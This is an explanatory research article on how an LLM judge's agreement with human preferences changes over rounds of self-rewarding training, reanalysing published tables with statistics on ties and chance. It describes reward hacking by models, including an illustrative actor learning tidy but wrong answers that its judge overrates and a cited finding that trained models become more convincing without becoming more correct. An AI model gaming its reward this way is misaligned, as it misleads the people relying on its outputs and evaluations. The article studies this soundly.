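# Judge drift in iterative self-training: why a model's judgments can improve, level off and then get worse

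## How a model is trained on its own judgments

Self-rewarding training is a method for improving a language model using its own grades. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them. Further training makes the highly graded answers more likely and the poorly graded ones less likely, and the resulting model repeats the cycle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

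Training a model on its own judgments was meant to avoid a bottleneck in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is limited by the quality of the human data, and it doesn't change while the language model improves. A model that grades itself might get better at grading as it gets better at answering. In the best-known measurement, the model's grades matched human rankings best after the second round of training and less well afterwards.

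The *actor* is the model when it writes responses, and the *judge* is the same model when it scores them. Training starts from a *seed model*, and one *round* is one cycle of writing responses, judging them and training on the result. *Judge drift* is a change over rounds in how well the judge's scores track human preferences.

### A language model as judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as graders of other models' answers. A judge can compare two answers or grade a single one, and its prompt can include a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But it tended to favor whichever answer came first, and it sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a math problem it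 could solve when asked separately. Padding easily misled the other judges in the study. Human preferences therefore remain an important reference for checking automated judges, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes.

Yuan and colleagues had their judge grade one response at a time, with no reference solution. The prompt contains a rubric of five points that add up:

1. One point if the response is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete.
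2. Another if it covers a substantial part of the question.
3. A third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. A fourth if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
5. A fifth if it fits the question impeccably, leaves out anything extraneous and shows expert knowledge.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. None of the five points is explicitly for correctness, so the judge can consider it only when interpreting the words "useful" and "expert". The fourth point is largely about form.

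The wording of the prompt greatly affects how often the model agrees with people. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked 65.1% of response pairs in the same order as people did when it used this rubric, but only 26.6% when it used another five-point prompt, which presented the grades as a multiple choice between levels of quality. Random ordering would match people on 50% of pairs, so the low figure probably reflects many ties that were counted as misses.

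Grading single answers has another drawback in self-rewarding training, where the judge model changes every round. Before this method was developed, Zheng and colleagues noted that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 good human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked the responses. They added 1,630 examples of judging. The ranked responses came without written justifications or scores, so a model produced them, and the researchers kept only those whose scores put the responses in the same order as people had. The rounds of self-training start from the resulting model, called the seed model.

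1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The actor samples four responses to each prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the four differ.
3. The judge scores each response three times, again with sampling, and the mean of the three is the response's score.
4. The responses with the highest and the lowest mean form a preference pair. If the two means are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
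5. Training on the pairs produces a new model.
6. The new model takes over as both actor and judge.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The researchers added no new human labels after the seed stage, but they did use an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

The repeated scoring in step 3 reduces the effect of chance and the number of ties. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that also trains the judge through a third role called the meta-judge, used seven responses per prompt and eleven judgments per response because the five-point scale often gave equal scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) independently supports this approach. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before grading, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, was 85.1% using its most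 likely score and 87.4% using the mean of its score distribution. Using the most likely score also produced the most ties.

Papers number iterations differently. Yuan and colleagues use "iteration 1" for the seed model, before any self-judging, so their iteration 3 has been through only two rounds. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, iteration 1 is the model after its first full round.

### The training step

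Step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised in order to train on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. For a prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

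Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after reading the prompt, and $q(y)$ is the probability under a reference model, a fixed copy of the model from the start of training. The logarithm $g(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred response has become since training began, and $g(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability of ordering the pair as the label does. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all pairs. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference; Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

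Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger change for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues explain that in ordinary RLHF, the tie to the reference keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If each round of a repeated loop uses its starting model as the reference, the tie limits only how far the model moves in that round, and its distance from the seed model can grow over several rounds.

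Original DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses each round. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) call this the main difference between the two.

### One prompt through a whole round

This example uses the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and four responses with invented scores. The last column shows how people would rank the responses.

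| Response | Content | Three scores | Mean | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six minutes in boiling water, then cold water | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 1 |
| B | The same advice inside a rambling paragraph | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | 2 |
| C | A friendly, well-organized guide that says twelve minutes | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 3 |
| D | A few remarks on the history of eggs | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | 4 |

C has the highest mean and D the lowest, so C becomes the preferred response and D the rejected one. A and B are not used. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some updates C is a hundred times as probable as under the reference and D a hundredth as probable. The difference of the logarithms is then 9.21, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.921. $\sigma(0.921)$ is 0.715, so the loss falls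 to 0.335.

DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a gap of 2.33 points has the same effect on the loss as a gap of a third of a point. The new model is more likely to write friendly, well-organized guides, and on this prompt it is also more likely to be wrong, since twelve minutes makes a hard yolk. A single bad pair among thousands does little harm, but if the judge generally overrates tidy wrong answers, the bad pairs all train the model to favor tidiness over correctness.

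### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a judge against people by measuring *pairwise agreement*, the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do. The same four responses make six pairs. The mean scores put A above B, and A, B and C above D, as people would, but they wrongly put C above A and B. Agreement is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%.

Ties complicate this. Suppose that the judge had scored each response only once and had given the middle score in each row: 4, 4, 4 and 3. It would then have ordered three pairs correctly and tied the other three. *Agreement with ties counted as half* would be (3 + 1.5) / 6, or 75%. *Agreement without ties* drops the tied pairs, so it would be 3 out of 3, or 100%, even though the judge gave the best response and a wrong one the same score. *Ties Matter* (2023) recommends looking at tied and untied pairs separately for this reason. This judge was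 right about every pair it ordered, but those were only half of the pairs that people ordered.

A single score also does better here than the mean of three, 75% against 67%. Averaging reduces chance variation but doesn't remove a consistent preference for tidy answers, and in this example it makes that preference visible.

*Spearman correlation* compares whole rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the formula is

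$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a response. By mean score the judge ranks C, A, B, D, and people rank A, B, C, D. The differences are 1 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, so the squares sum to 6 and $\rho$ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Researchers compute it for each prompt and average over prompts. The test set that Yuan and colleagues used had 2.85 ranked responses per prompt on average, and with three untied responses the correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so the average needs many prompts to settle down.

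### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The judge's score is a *proxy reward*, which training maximizes in place of the quality that people want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve real quality, or that lower it. Response C is a small example of reward hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal version. Call a system's way of behaving its policy, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the true and the proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies such that

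$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy and worsens the real thing. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) and less true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. That escape is fragile, however. Once the set of policies includes every way of mixing behaviors at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that only a trivial pair, in which one reward is constant, is unhackable.

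By that standard nearly every proxy is hackable, and the practical question is whether training leads to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In self-rewarding training, an actor that improves for two rounds and then loses half the gain while its scores keep climbing would not meet this test, because it would still be better than the seed model. Its later rounds would count as reward hacking under the broader definition. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can happen in their framework, and under what circumstances.

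### One set of weights, two questions

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score in every round, so a rising average score means that the responses have changed. But the reward model becomes outdated, because it learned from responses by an early version of the actor, and later responses resemble those less and less.

Self-rewarding training has a *live judge*, which changes as the actor is trained because the two share the same weights. The pairs in step 5 contain ordinary responses and hardly anything that resembles a grading task, so the change in judging is a side effect. Yuan and colleagues hoped it would be beneficial, because grading by a rubric is a form of instruction following. But a rising average score may mean that the responses are better, that the judge has become more lenient, or that the actor has learned to produce what the judge overrates. In the survey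 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, kept its judge frozen throughout as a control, so that the judge and actor could not adapt to each other.

"The judge is getting worse" can mean two things. Let $E(j, a)$ be the share of wrong verdicts when the judge from round $j$ scores responses by the actor from round $a$.

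- **Is the judge worse on a fixed test set?** Hold the responses constant and let $j$ grow. Any change comes from the judge.
- **Is the judge wrong more often on the responses that the actor now writes?** Hold the judge constant and let $a$ grow. Any change comes from the actor.

The training loop runs along $E(t, t)$, where both change at once, so a measurement taken there cannot separate their effects.

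*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a judge can accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers even when the judge itself has not changed. Zhou trained models on their own verdicts about grade-school math, where an answer key determines what is correct. The original judge scored the actor's wrong answers before and after a round of training. Its weights stayed the same, so its performance on any fixed test set could not have declined. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed.

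Most published figures on self-rewarding judges come from fixed test sets. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested its judges on responses that people wrote and ranked, and on responses that the seed model wrote and GPT-4 ranked. Neither set contains responses from the later actors. A judge could become less accurate on human-written responses, which are no longer in its training data, and still rank its own model's responses as well as before.

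## What was measured: agreement with people rises, then falls

Yuan and colleagues measured their judge's agreement with people over two rounds of self-training, and it was still rising when they stopped. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trained a smaller model for four rounds. Its judge agreed with people most after round 2 and less in rounds 3 and 4. The two results are compatible because the first study ended after round 2, when agreement peaked in the second.

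### Two rounds with Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues tested their judges on ranked Open Assistant responses kept out of training. The test set contained 541 judging examples, or about 190 prompts with an average of 2.85 responses each.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Whole ranking correct | Perfect scores that people ranked first | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained only on good answers | 65.1% | 10.1% | 39.6% | 0.253 | 0.233 |
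| Seed model, with judging examples added | 78.7% | 13.1% | 41.5% | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 14.3% | 44.3% | 0.331 | 0.315 |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 14.3% | 43.2% | 0.349 | 0.324 |

Of the 16.6 points between the first judge and the last, 13.6 came before any self-training, from judging examples that the researchers had filtered using human rankings. Those examples came from the same collection as the test, so some of this gain may reflect familiarity with this kind of response and ranking. Two rounds of self-training added the other 3.0 points. In the second round, the share of rankings the judge got entirely right stayed the same, and the share of its perfect scores that went to people's favorite response fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, and they listed as a limitation that they had run only a few iterations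 in a single setting.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the definition of pairwise accuracy doesn't specify how to count tied scores. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A judge that ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly would therefore have a correlation of about 0.63, about twice the reported 0.324. Averaging over prompts instead of pairs could explain part of the gap, but the column for whole rankings suggests that ties also contribute. Random rankings without ties would be exactly right for half of the two-response prompts and a sixth of the three-response prompts, which comes to at least a fifth of this test set. The best judges ranked only 14.3% of prompts exactly right, so they must have tied many pairs. The accuracy figure probably leaves those pairs out or counts them as correct.

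This also affects the 26.6% agreement that the multiple-choice prompt produced. The Spearman correlation with that prompt was −0.18, so the judge apparently ranked responses backwards more often than correctly. From the percentage alone, ties counted as misses had seemed a likely cause of the low agreement.

Chance could also account for the gains from self-training, which were 1.7 and 1.3 points in the two rounds. The standard error of a percentage, which is the usual size of its chance error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs. The test set has somewhat more than 500 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or more if the figure leaves out tied pairs. The correlations also rose in both rounds, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but they come from the same responses and so aren't independent evidence.

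### Four rounds with Llama 3 8B

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers first trained it on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues, then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each. They trained the actor on pairs of responses in every round. In rounds 1 and 2, they also trained the judge directly, on pairs of judgments in which the meta-judge had picked the better one.

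The baseline was ordinary self-rewarding training on the same model, with some added control of response length. It did not include training on pairs of judgments in any round.

The human test set again had 190 Open Assistant prompts, probably the same ones, with 580 ranked responses. Each response's score was the average of eleven judgments.

| Judge | Agreement, ties as half | Agreement without ties | Spearman |
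|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.81% | 64.18% | 0.315 |
| With judging examples | 63.20% | 64.59% | 0.321 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 57.73% | 61.98% | 0.210 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 66.64% | 68.33% | 0.382 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 63.35% | 65.24% | 0.329 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 62.96% | 64.82% | 0.326 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 63.04% | 65.04% | 0.298 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 64.14% | 67.17% | 0.347 |
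| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 60.23% | 61.63% | 0.251 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 61.48% | 62.22% | 0.283 |

With meta-rewarding, the judge's agreement with people fell five points below that of the starting Llama model in round 1, then peaked in round 2. By the end of round 4 it had fallen back to 62.96% of pairs, close to the starting model's 62.81%. Agreement therefore rises and then falls only if measured from round 1. The self-rewarding baseline also peaked in round 2, but at a lower level, and ended 1.3 points below the starting model.

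The judging examples added only 0.4 points here, compared with 13.6 for Llama 2 70B. One reason may be that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already follow a grading rubric fairly well. Another may be the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It was about a hundredth of the one Yuan and colleagues used at this stage.

The actor continued to improve after round 2, while the judge's agreement with people fell. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the meta-rewarding model's length-adjusted win rate rose in every round, from 27.85% after the first to 39.44% after the fourth. The self-rewarding baseline's rose from 26.93% to 35.49%, with little gain in the last round.

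### How much of the change comes from ties

The two agreement columns together reveal how often each judge gave tied scores. Let $t$ be the share of tied pairs, $u$ the agreement without ties and $a$ the agreement with ties counted as half. Then

$$a = (1-t)\,u + \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{u-a}{u-\tfrac12}$$

For meta-rewarding in round 1, this gives (61.98 − 57.73) / (61.98 − 50), or 35%. In round 2 it gives 1.69 / 18.33, or 9%.

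The exact counts can also be recovered. All the agreement figures fit a test set of 640 pairs to the second decimal, if the researchers truncated them instead of rounding. The following counts reproduce both columns.

| Judge | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 371 | 62 | 207 |
| With judging examples | 374 | 61 | 205 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 256 | 227 | 157 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 397 | 59 | 184 |
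| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 366 | 79 | 195 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 363 | 80 | 197 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 361 | 85 | 194 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 354 | 113 | 173 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 347 | 77 | 216 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 374 | 39 | 227 |

Agreement with people dipped in round 1 mainly because the judge gave many responses the same score. It tied more than three times as many pairs as the untouched model did, although it put fewer in the wrong order, 157 against 207. On the pairs that it did order, its agreement was only two points lower than the untouched model's.

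Part of the jump from round 1 to round 2 therefore came from the judge tying fewer pairs. If the round 1 judge had tied only 9% of pairs and ordered the others as accurately as before, its agreement would have been 60.9%, a gain of 3.1 points out of the 8.9-point jump. If the improvement in accuracy is counted first, the reduction in ties accounts for 4.8 points. Fewer ties therefore explain between a third and a little over half of the jump, and better ordering explains the rest. This may understate the contribution of better ordering, since the pairs that the judge no longer tied were probably among the harder ones.

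Ties explain very little of the fall in round 3. The meta-rewarding judge got 31 fewer pairs right, tied 20 more and got 11 more wrong, and its agreement fell by about as much without ties as with them. The self-rewarding baseline tied 36 fewer pairs in round 3 than in round 2 and got 43 more wrong. Its agreement fell by 5.5 points without ties, and counting ties as half made the fall look smaller, at 3.9 points. In round 4 it got more pairs right than in any earlier round, and also more wrong, because it hardly ever gave a tie.

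### Whether the fall could be chance

With 640 pairs and agreement of about 65%, the standard error of the agreement rate is 1.9 points, or 1.8 after allowing for ties. If two judges were tested on separate sets of this size, the difference between their results would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Agreement fell by 3.3 points from round 2 to round 3. Two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so on this calculation the fall is weak evidence that the judge got worse.

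Measuring the fall from the peak makes chance seem a less likely explanation than it is, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be a lucky one. Four equally good judges, each with an independent error of 1.8 points, would on average show a gap of 3.7 points between the best and the worst. The four rounds of the self-rewarding baseline span 3.9 points, close to that average. The four rounds of meta-rewarding span 8.9 points, which is hard to attribute to chance, but that range runs from the dip to the peak, so the statistical evidence is stronger for the dip than for the fall.

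All the judges scored the same responses, so only the pairs on which the verdict changed affect the comparison. These calculations instead treat each judge as if it had scored a separate set. Counting ties as half, the round 3 judge got the equivalent of 21 fewer pairs right than the round 2 judge. Leaving ties aside, suppose that it got 51 pairs wrong that the round 2 judge had right, and 30 right that the round 2 judge had wrong. The standard error of the net loss would then be about $\sqrt{51+30}$, or 9 pairs, and a loss of 21 would be fairly convincing. If the changes were 111 and 90, the standard error would be about 14 pairs and the same loss could easily be chance. The loss is significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 115 pairs changed. The published figures contain only totals, so they don't show how many did.

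Clustering has the opposite effect. The 640 pairs come from only 190 prompts, and pairs from one prompt share responses. If a prompt has four responses and the judge badly overrates the worst of them, it gets all three pairs containing that response wrong. A common correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt (3.4 on average here) and $r$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. If $r$ were 0.3, the standard error would grow by about 30%, from 1.8 to 2.3 points. In the extreme case where the judge gets either all or none of each prompt's pairs right, the test would amount to 190 independent items and the standard error would be 3.2 points.

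The Spearman correlations give a rough check because they are averaged over prompts, which allows for clustering. With about three responses per prompt, the correlation for a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the average over 190 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. The fall from 0.382 to 0.329 is about one standard error, without accounting for both judges having seen the same prompts. Settling the question would require resampling whole prompts many times and comparing the two judges on each sample, which can't be done without the individual scores.

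None of this accounts for chance in the training itself. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives one value per round, with no repeated runs, and another run from the same starting point might have peaked in a different round. Both series peak in round 2, but this is only mild support for a common pattern, because two unrelated series of four values would peak in the same position a quarter of the time.

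### What else changed between rounds

The procedure changed between rounds. Each round ran for ten epochs, or passes through the training pairs, and the researchers selected one saved model from a different point in training each time. They also adjusted the length control from round to round. Their appendix lists these choices but gives no criterion for them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
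|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rewarding: direct judge training | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meta-rewarding: length setting | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Meta-rewarding: epoch selected | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-rewarding: direct judge training | no | no | no | no |
| Self-rewarding: length setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Self-rewarding: epoch selected | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A higher length setting gives shorter responses more of an advantage when scores are close. This setting stayed the same between rounds 2 and 3 in both series, so a change in it cannot have caused the fall. In the meta-rewarding series, both this setting and the number of epochs changed between rounds 1 and 2, and either may have contributed to the rise.

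Direct judge training is the more serious confound, because in the meta-rewarding series it stopped in the same round after which agreement fell. The researchers report that the meta-judge's bias towards judgments in a particular position had hindered further improvement in round 3. The judge may have lost some of its skill without this training, which could explain the fall most simply in that series. But the self-rewarding baseline never had direct judge training, and its agreement fell slightly more. Unless one of the two falls is chance, something common to both series must have played a part. One candidate is that both kept training the actor on its own responses.

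The number of epochs does not explain both declines either. Agreement fell in both series between rounds 2 and 3, although the number of epochs doubled in the self-rewarding series and halved in the meta-rewarding series.

Judge training may still have had a lasting benefit. The meta-rewarding judge was ahead of the self-rewarding one by 3.1 points in round 3 and 1.5 points in round 4, but both gaps could be due to chance. A direct test would continue training two copies of the round 2 model, one with judge training and one without, and keep every other setting the same.

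### Agreement with GPT-4 kept rising

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also compared its judges with GPT-4 on responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These should be closer to most judges' training data than human-written responses are, because the judges are trained by scoring a model's own output.

The researchers selected test pairs in two ways. In the first, the Llama model wrote two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them twice, once in each order. The researchers kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4's two verdicts matched and tested every judge on them. In the second, the pairs depended on the judge being tested. The Llama model wrote seven responses to each prompt, the judge scored all of them, and GPT-4 compared the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

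| Judge | Fixed pairs, without ties | Self-chosen pairs, ties as half | Self-chosen pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.49% | 55.80% | 61.03% |
| With judging examples | 51.79% | 61.66% | 73.51% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 57.23% | 60.06% | 68.75% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 56.58% | 61.57% | 72.34% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 61.24% | 63.43% | 76.80% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 59.54% | 64.50% | 79.33% |
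| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 57.97% | 55.17% | 59.59% |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 53.43% | 54.89% | 60.00% |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 55.90% | 61.13% | 72.68% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 53.12% | 64.44% | 78.42% |

Agreement on the fixed pairs shows no clear trend. With 170 pairs, the standard error is close to 4 points, and every judge scored between 51% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On self-chosen pairs, the model had reached 73.51% agreement without ties with the judging examples. In both series, this agreement fell in round 1 and then rose in every later round. In the self-rewarding baseline, it rose by 12.7 points between rounds 2 and 3, while agreement with people fell by 3.9 points.

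The 79.33% figure covers only about half of the pairs, because the formula for ties gives that judge a tie rate of 51%. GPT-4's verdicts clearly matched the judge's choice on 39% of all pairs and clearly contradicted it on 10%. The judge is unlikely to have given all seven responses the same average score very often, so most of the ties probably came from GPT-4 changing its verdict when the responses swapped places.

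Letting the judge choose the pairs also makes the test easier. The highest- and lowest-scoring of seven responses usually differ more in quality than two random ones do, even if the judge is mediocre. Suppose that true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $r$ between them. The judge then orders a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

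which is 60% if $r$ is 0.3. The same judge's top and bottom picks out of seven lie about 2.7 standard deviations apart in score, and it has those two in the right order about 72% of the time. Working backwards, 79% on self-chosen pairs corresponds to about 63% on random pairs, and the untouched Llama model's 61% corresponds to about 55%. A rise of 18 points on self-chosen pairs would then be a rise of about 8 points on random ones. The fixed pairs show a rise of 3 points, with too much noise to exclude 8.

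Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because each judge faced different pairs. A judge could raise its score by picking responses that differ in a feature GPT-4 rewards, such as length, without getting better at separating responses of similar form. The judging examples alone raised the score on self-chosen pairs by 12.5 points, although agreement with people hardly moved and agreement on the fixed pairs fell.

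Still, the self-chosen figure is relevant to self-rewarding training, because the loop also trains on the responses the judge scores highest and lowest. A judge that is reliable at the extremes can therefore produce good training pairs even if it is poor at close calls. But the self-chosen test set, like the human one, has no responses from the later actors.

The rise in agreement with GPT-4 and the fall in agreement with people may both be real. The researchers suggested that the judge had moved away from human-written responses as its training data came to consist of model-written ones. But the tests also differ in who supplied the verdicts and how the pairs were selected, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference was responsible. If people ranked the model-written responses, the tests would no longer differ in who supplied the verdicts.

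### The published version and later accounts

The first version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* appeared in July 2024. It stated that the improvement in agreement with people did not last into later rounds, and it listed as a limitation that the judge made only limited progress on responses it had not written. The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, has the same judge results but omits both statements and moves the results on fixed pairs to the appendix. It still describes a notable increase in correlation with human judgment, so a reader has to consult the appendix to see the fall.

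*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), describes the gains in agreement with people as diminishing in later rounds and attributes this to the shift between human-written and model-written responses. The survey draws on the same results and adds no new measurement, so it is not a replication. "Diminishing" also understates the result, because the judge's agreement with people ended within 0.2 points of where it started.

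## Why agreement can rise at first and then stop

A judge can come to agree with people more often without new human labels if it already has some ability that its verdicts don't fully reflect. In self-rewarding training, three mechanisms could use that ability to improve the verdicts. Practice at following instructions may also improve grading, averaging cancels random errors in the scores, and training concentrates the model on answers it already rates highly. The gains from all three eventually run out, so they could explain a plateau as well as a rise.

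### Better instruction following may carry over to judging

Yuan and colleagues attributed their judge's improvement to better instruction following, which should also help a model apply a rubric. Their model did get better at following instructions. When GPT-4 compared answers from successive models, the model after round 1 beat the seed model on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The model after round 2 beat the round 1 model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Agreement with people rose by only 1.7 and 1.3 points in the same rounds, so the improvement carried over to judging only weakly, if at all.

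The seed stage provides some evidence that a model can get better at judging without getting better at answering. Adding judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points but didn't improve the answers. In a direct comparison, the models trained with and without those examples each won about 31% of the time. Better answering could still help judging, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The gains were also uneven, with no improvement in the model's win rate on mathematics and logical reasoning. Between the seed model and round 2, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school math and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. A judge trained this way might apply the rubric more consistently, but it would be no more likely to notice a factual error, such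 as a twelve-minute boiling time for a soft yolk.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the actor's win rate kept rising after agreement had peaked, so carry-over alone doesn't explain the later rounds. Perhaps only a one-time gain carries over, such as learning to work through the rubric point by point, or perhaps the carry-over continues while something else makes the judge worse.

### A model of bias and noise

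The effect of averaging is easiest to see in a simple model, which is illustrative and not fitted to any experiment. Suppose that when the judge grades response $i$ for the $j$-th time, its score is

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the response as people see it. The bias $b_i$ is how much the judge consistently overrates or underrates that response, and the noise $e_{ij}$ varies each time the judge rates it. If the judge overrated every response by the same amount, their order wouldn't change, so only differences in bias matter.

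Let bias and noise follow independent bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$. If two responses differ in quality by $\Delta$ and the judge averages $k$ scores for each, it puts them in the right order with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/k)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The factor of 2 is there because both responses contribute errors. With a quality gap of 0.5, noise of 1 and bias of 0.6, a single judgment gives $0.5/\sqrt{2.72}$, or 0.30, and $\Phi(0.30)$ is about 62%.

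| Judgments averaged | Agreement with bias SD 0.6 | Agreement with bias SD 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 63% |
| 11 | 70% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 65% |

Averaging judgments removes noise but not bias. Averaging even an unlimited number of judgments with a bias of 0.9 gives lower agreement than averaging three with a bias of 0.6.

Training could make some of the benefit of averaging permanent. The judge's average scores determine the preference pairs, so the pairs contain fewer random errors than pairs based on single judgments. The random errors that remain differ from prompt to prompt and don't push the model in a consistent direction. If learning from the pairs also affects the model's grading, a single judgment by the new model could be about as good as an average of several by the old one. This gain ends once the noise is gone. If training increases the bias in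 the meantime, agreement falls.

### Noise removal explains little of the measured rise

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is a good test of this explanation because the researchers averaged eleven judgments per response whenever they compared a judge with people, which removed most of the noise even before training. In the table above, removing the rest would raise agreement from 70% to 72%. The paper's starting model had an agreement of 62.8%, which would require a bias of about 1.04 if the quality gap and noise were the same as in the table. Removing all the remaining noise would then raise agreement by only half a percentage point.

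Agreement actually rose 3.8 points from the starting model to round 2. Noise could explain all of that rise only if the noise in a single judgment had a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than four times the quality gap. The researchers' early experiments also suggest that averaging eleven judgments left little noise, since averaging more gave a similar or worse correlation with human rankings.

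To reproduce the measured agreement with the noise fixed at 1, the bias would have to fall from 1.04 to 0.76 by round 2 and return to 1.03 by round 4. The model has no ties, and some of these differences may be due to chance, so these numbers only show how large a change in bias the results would require.

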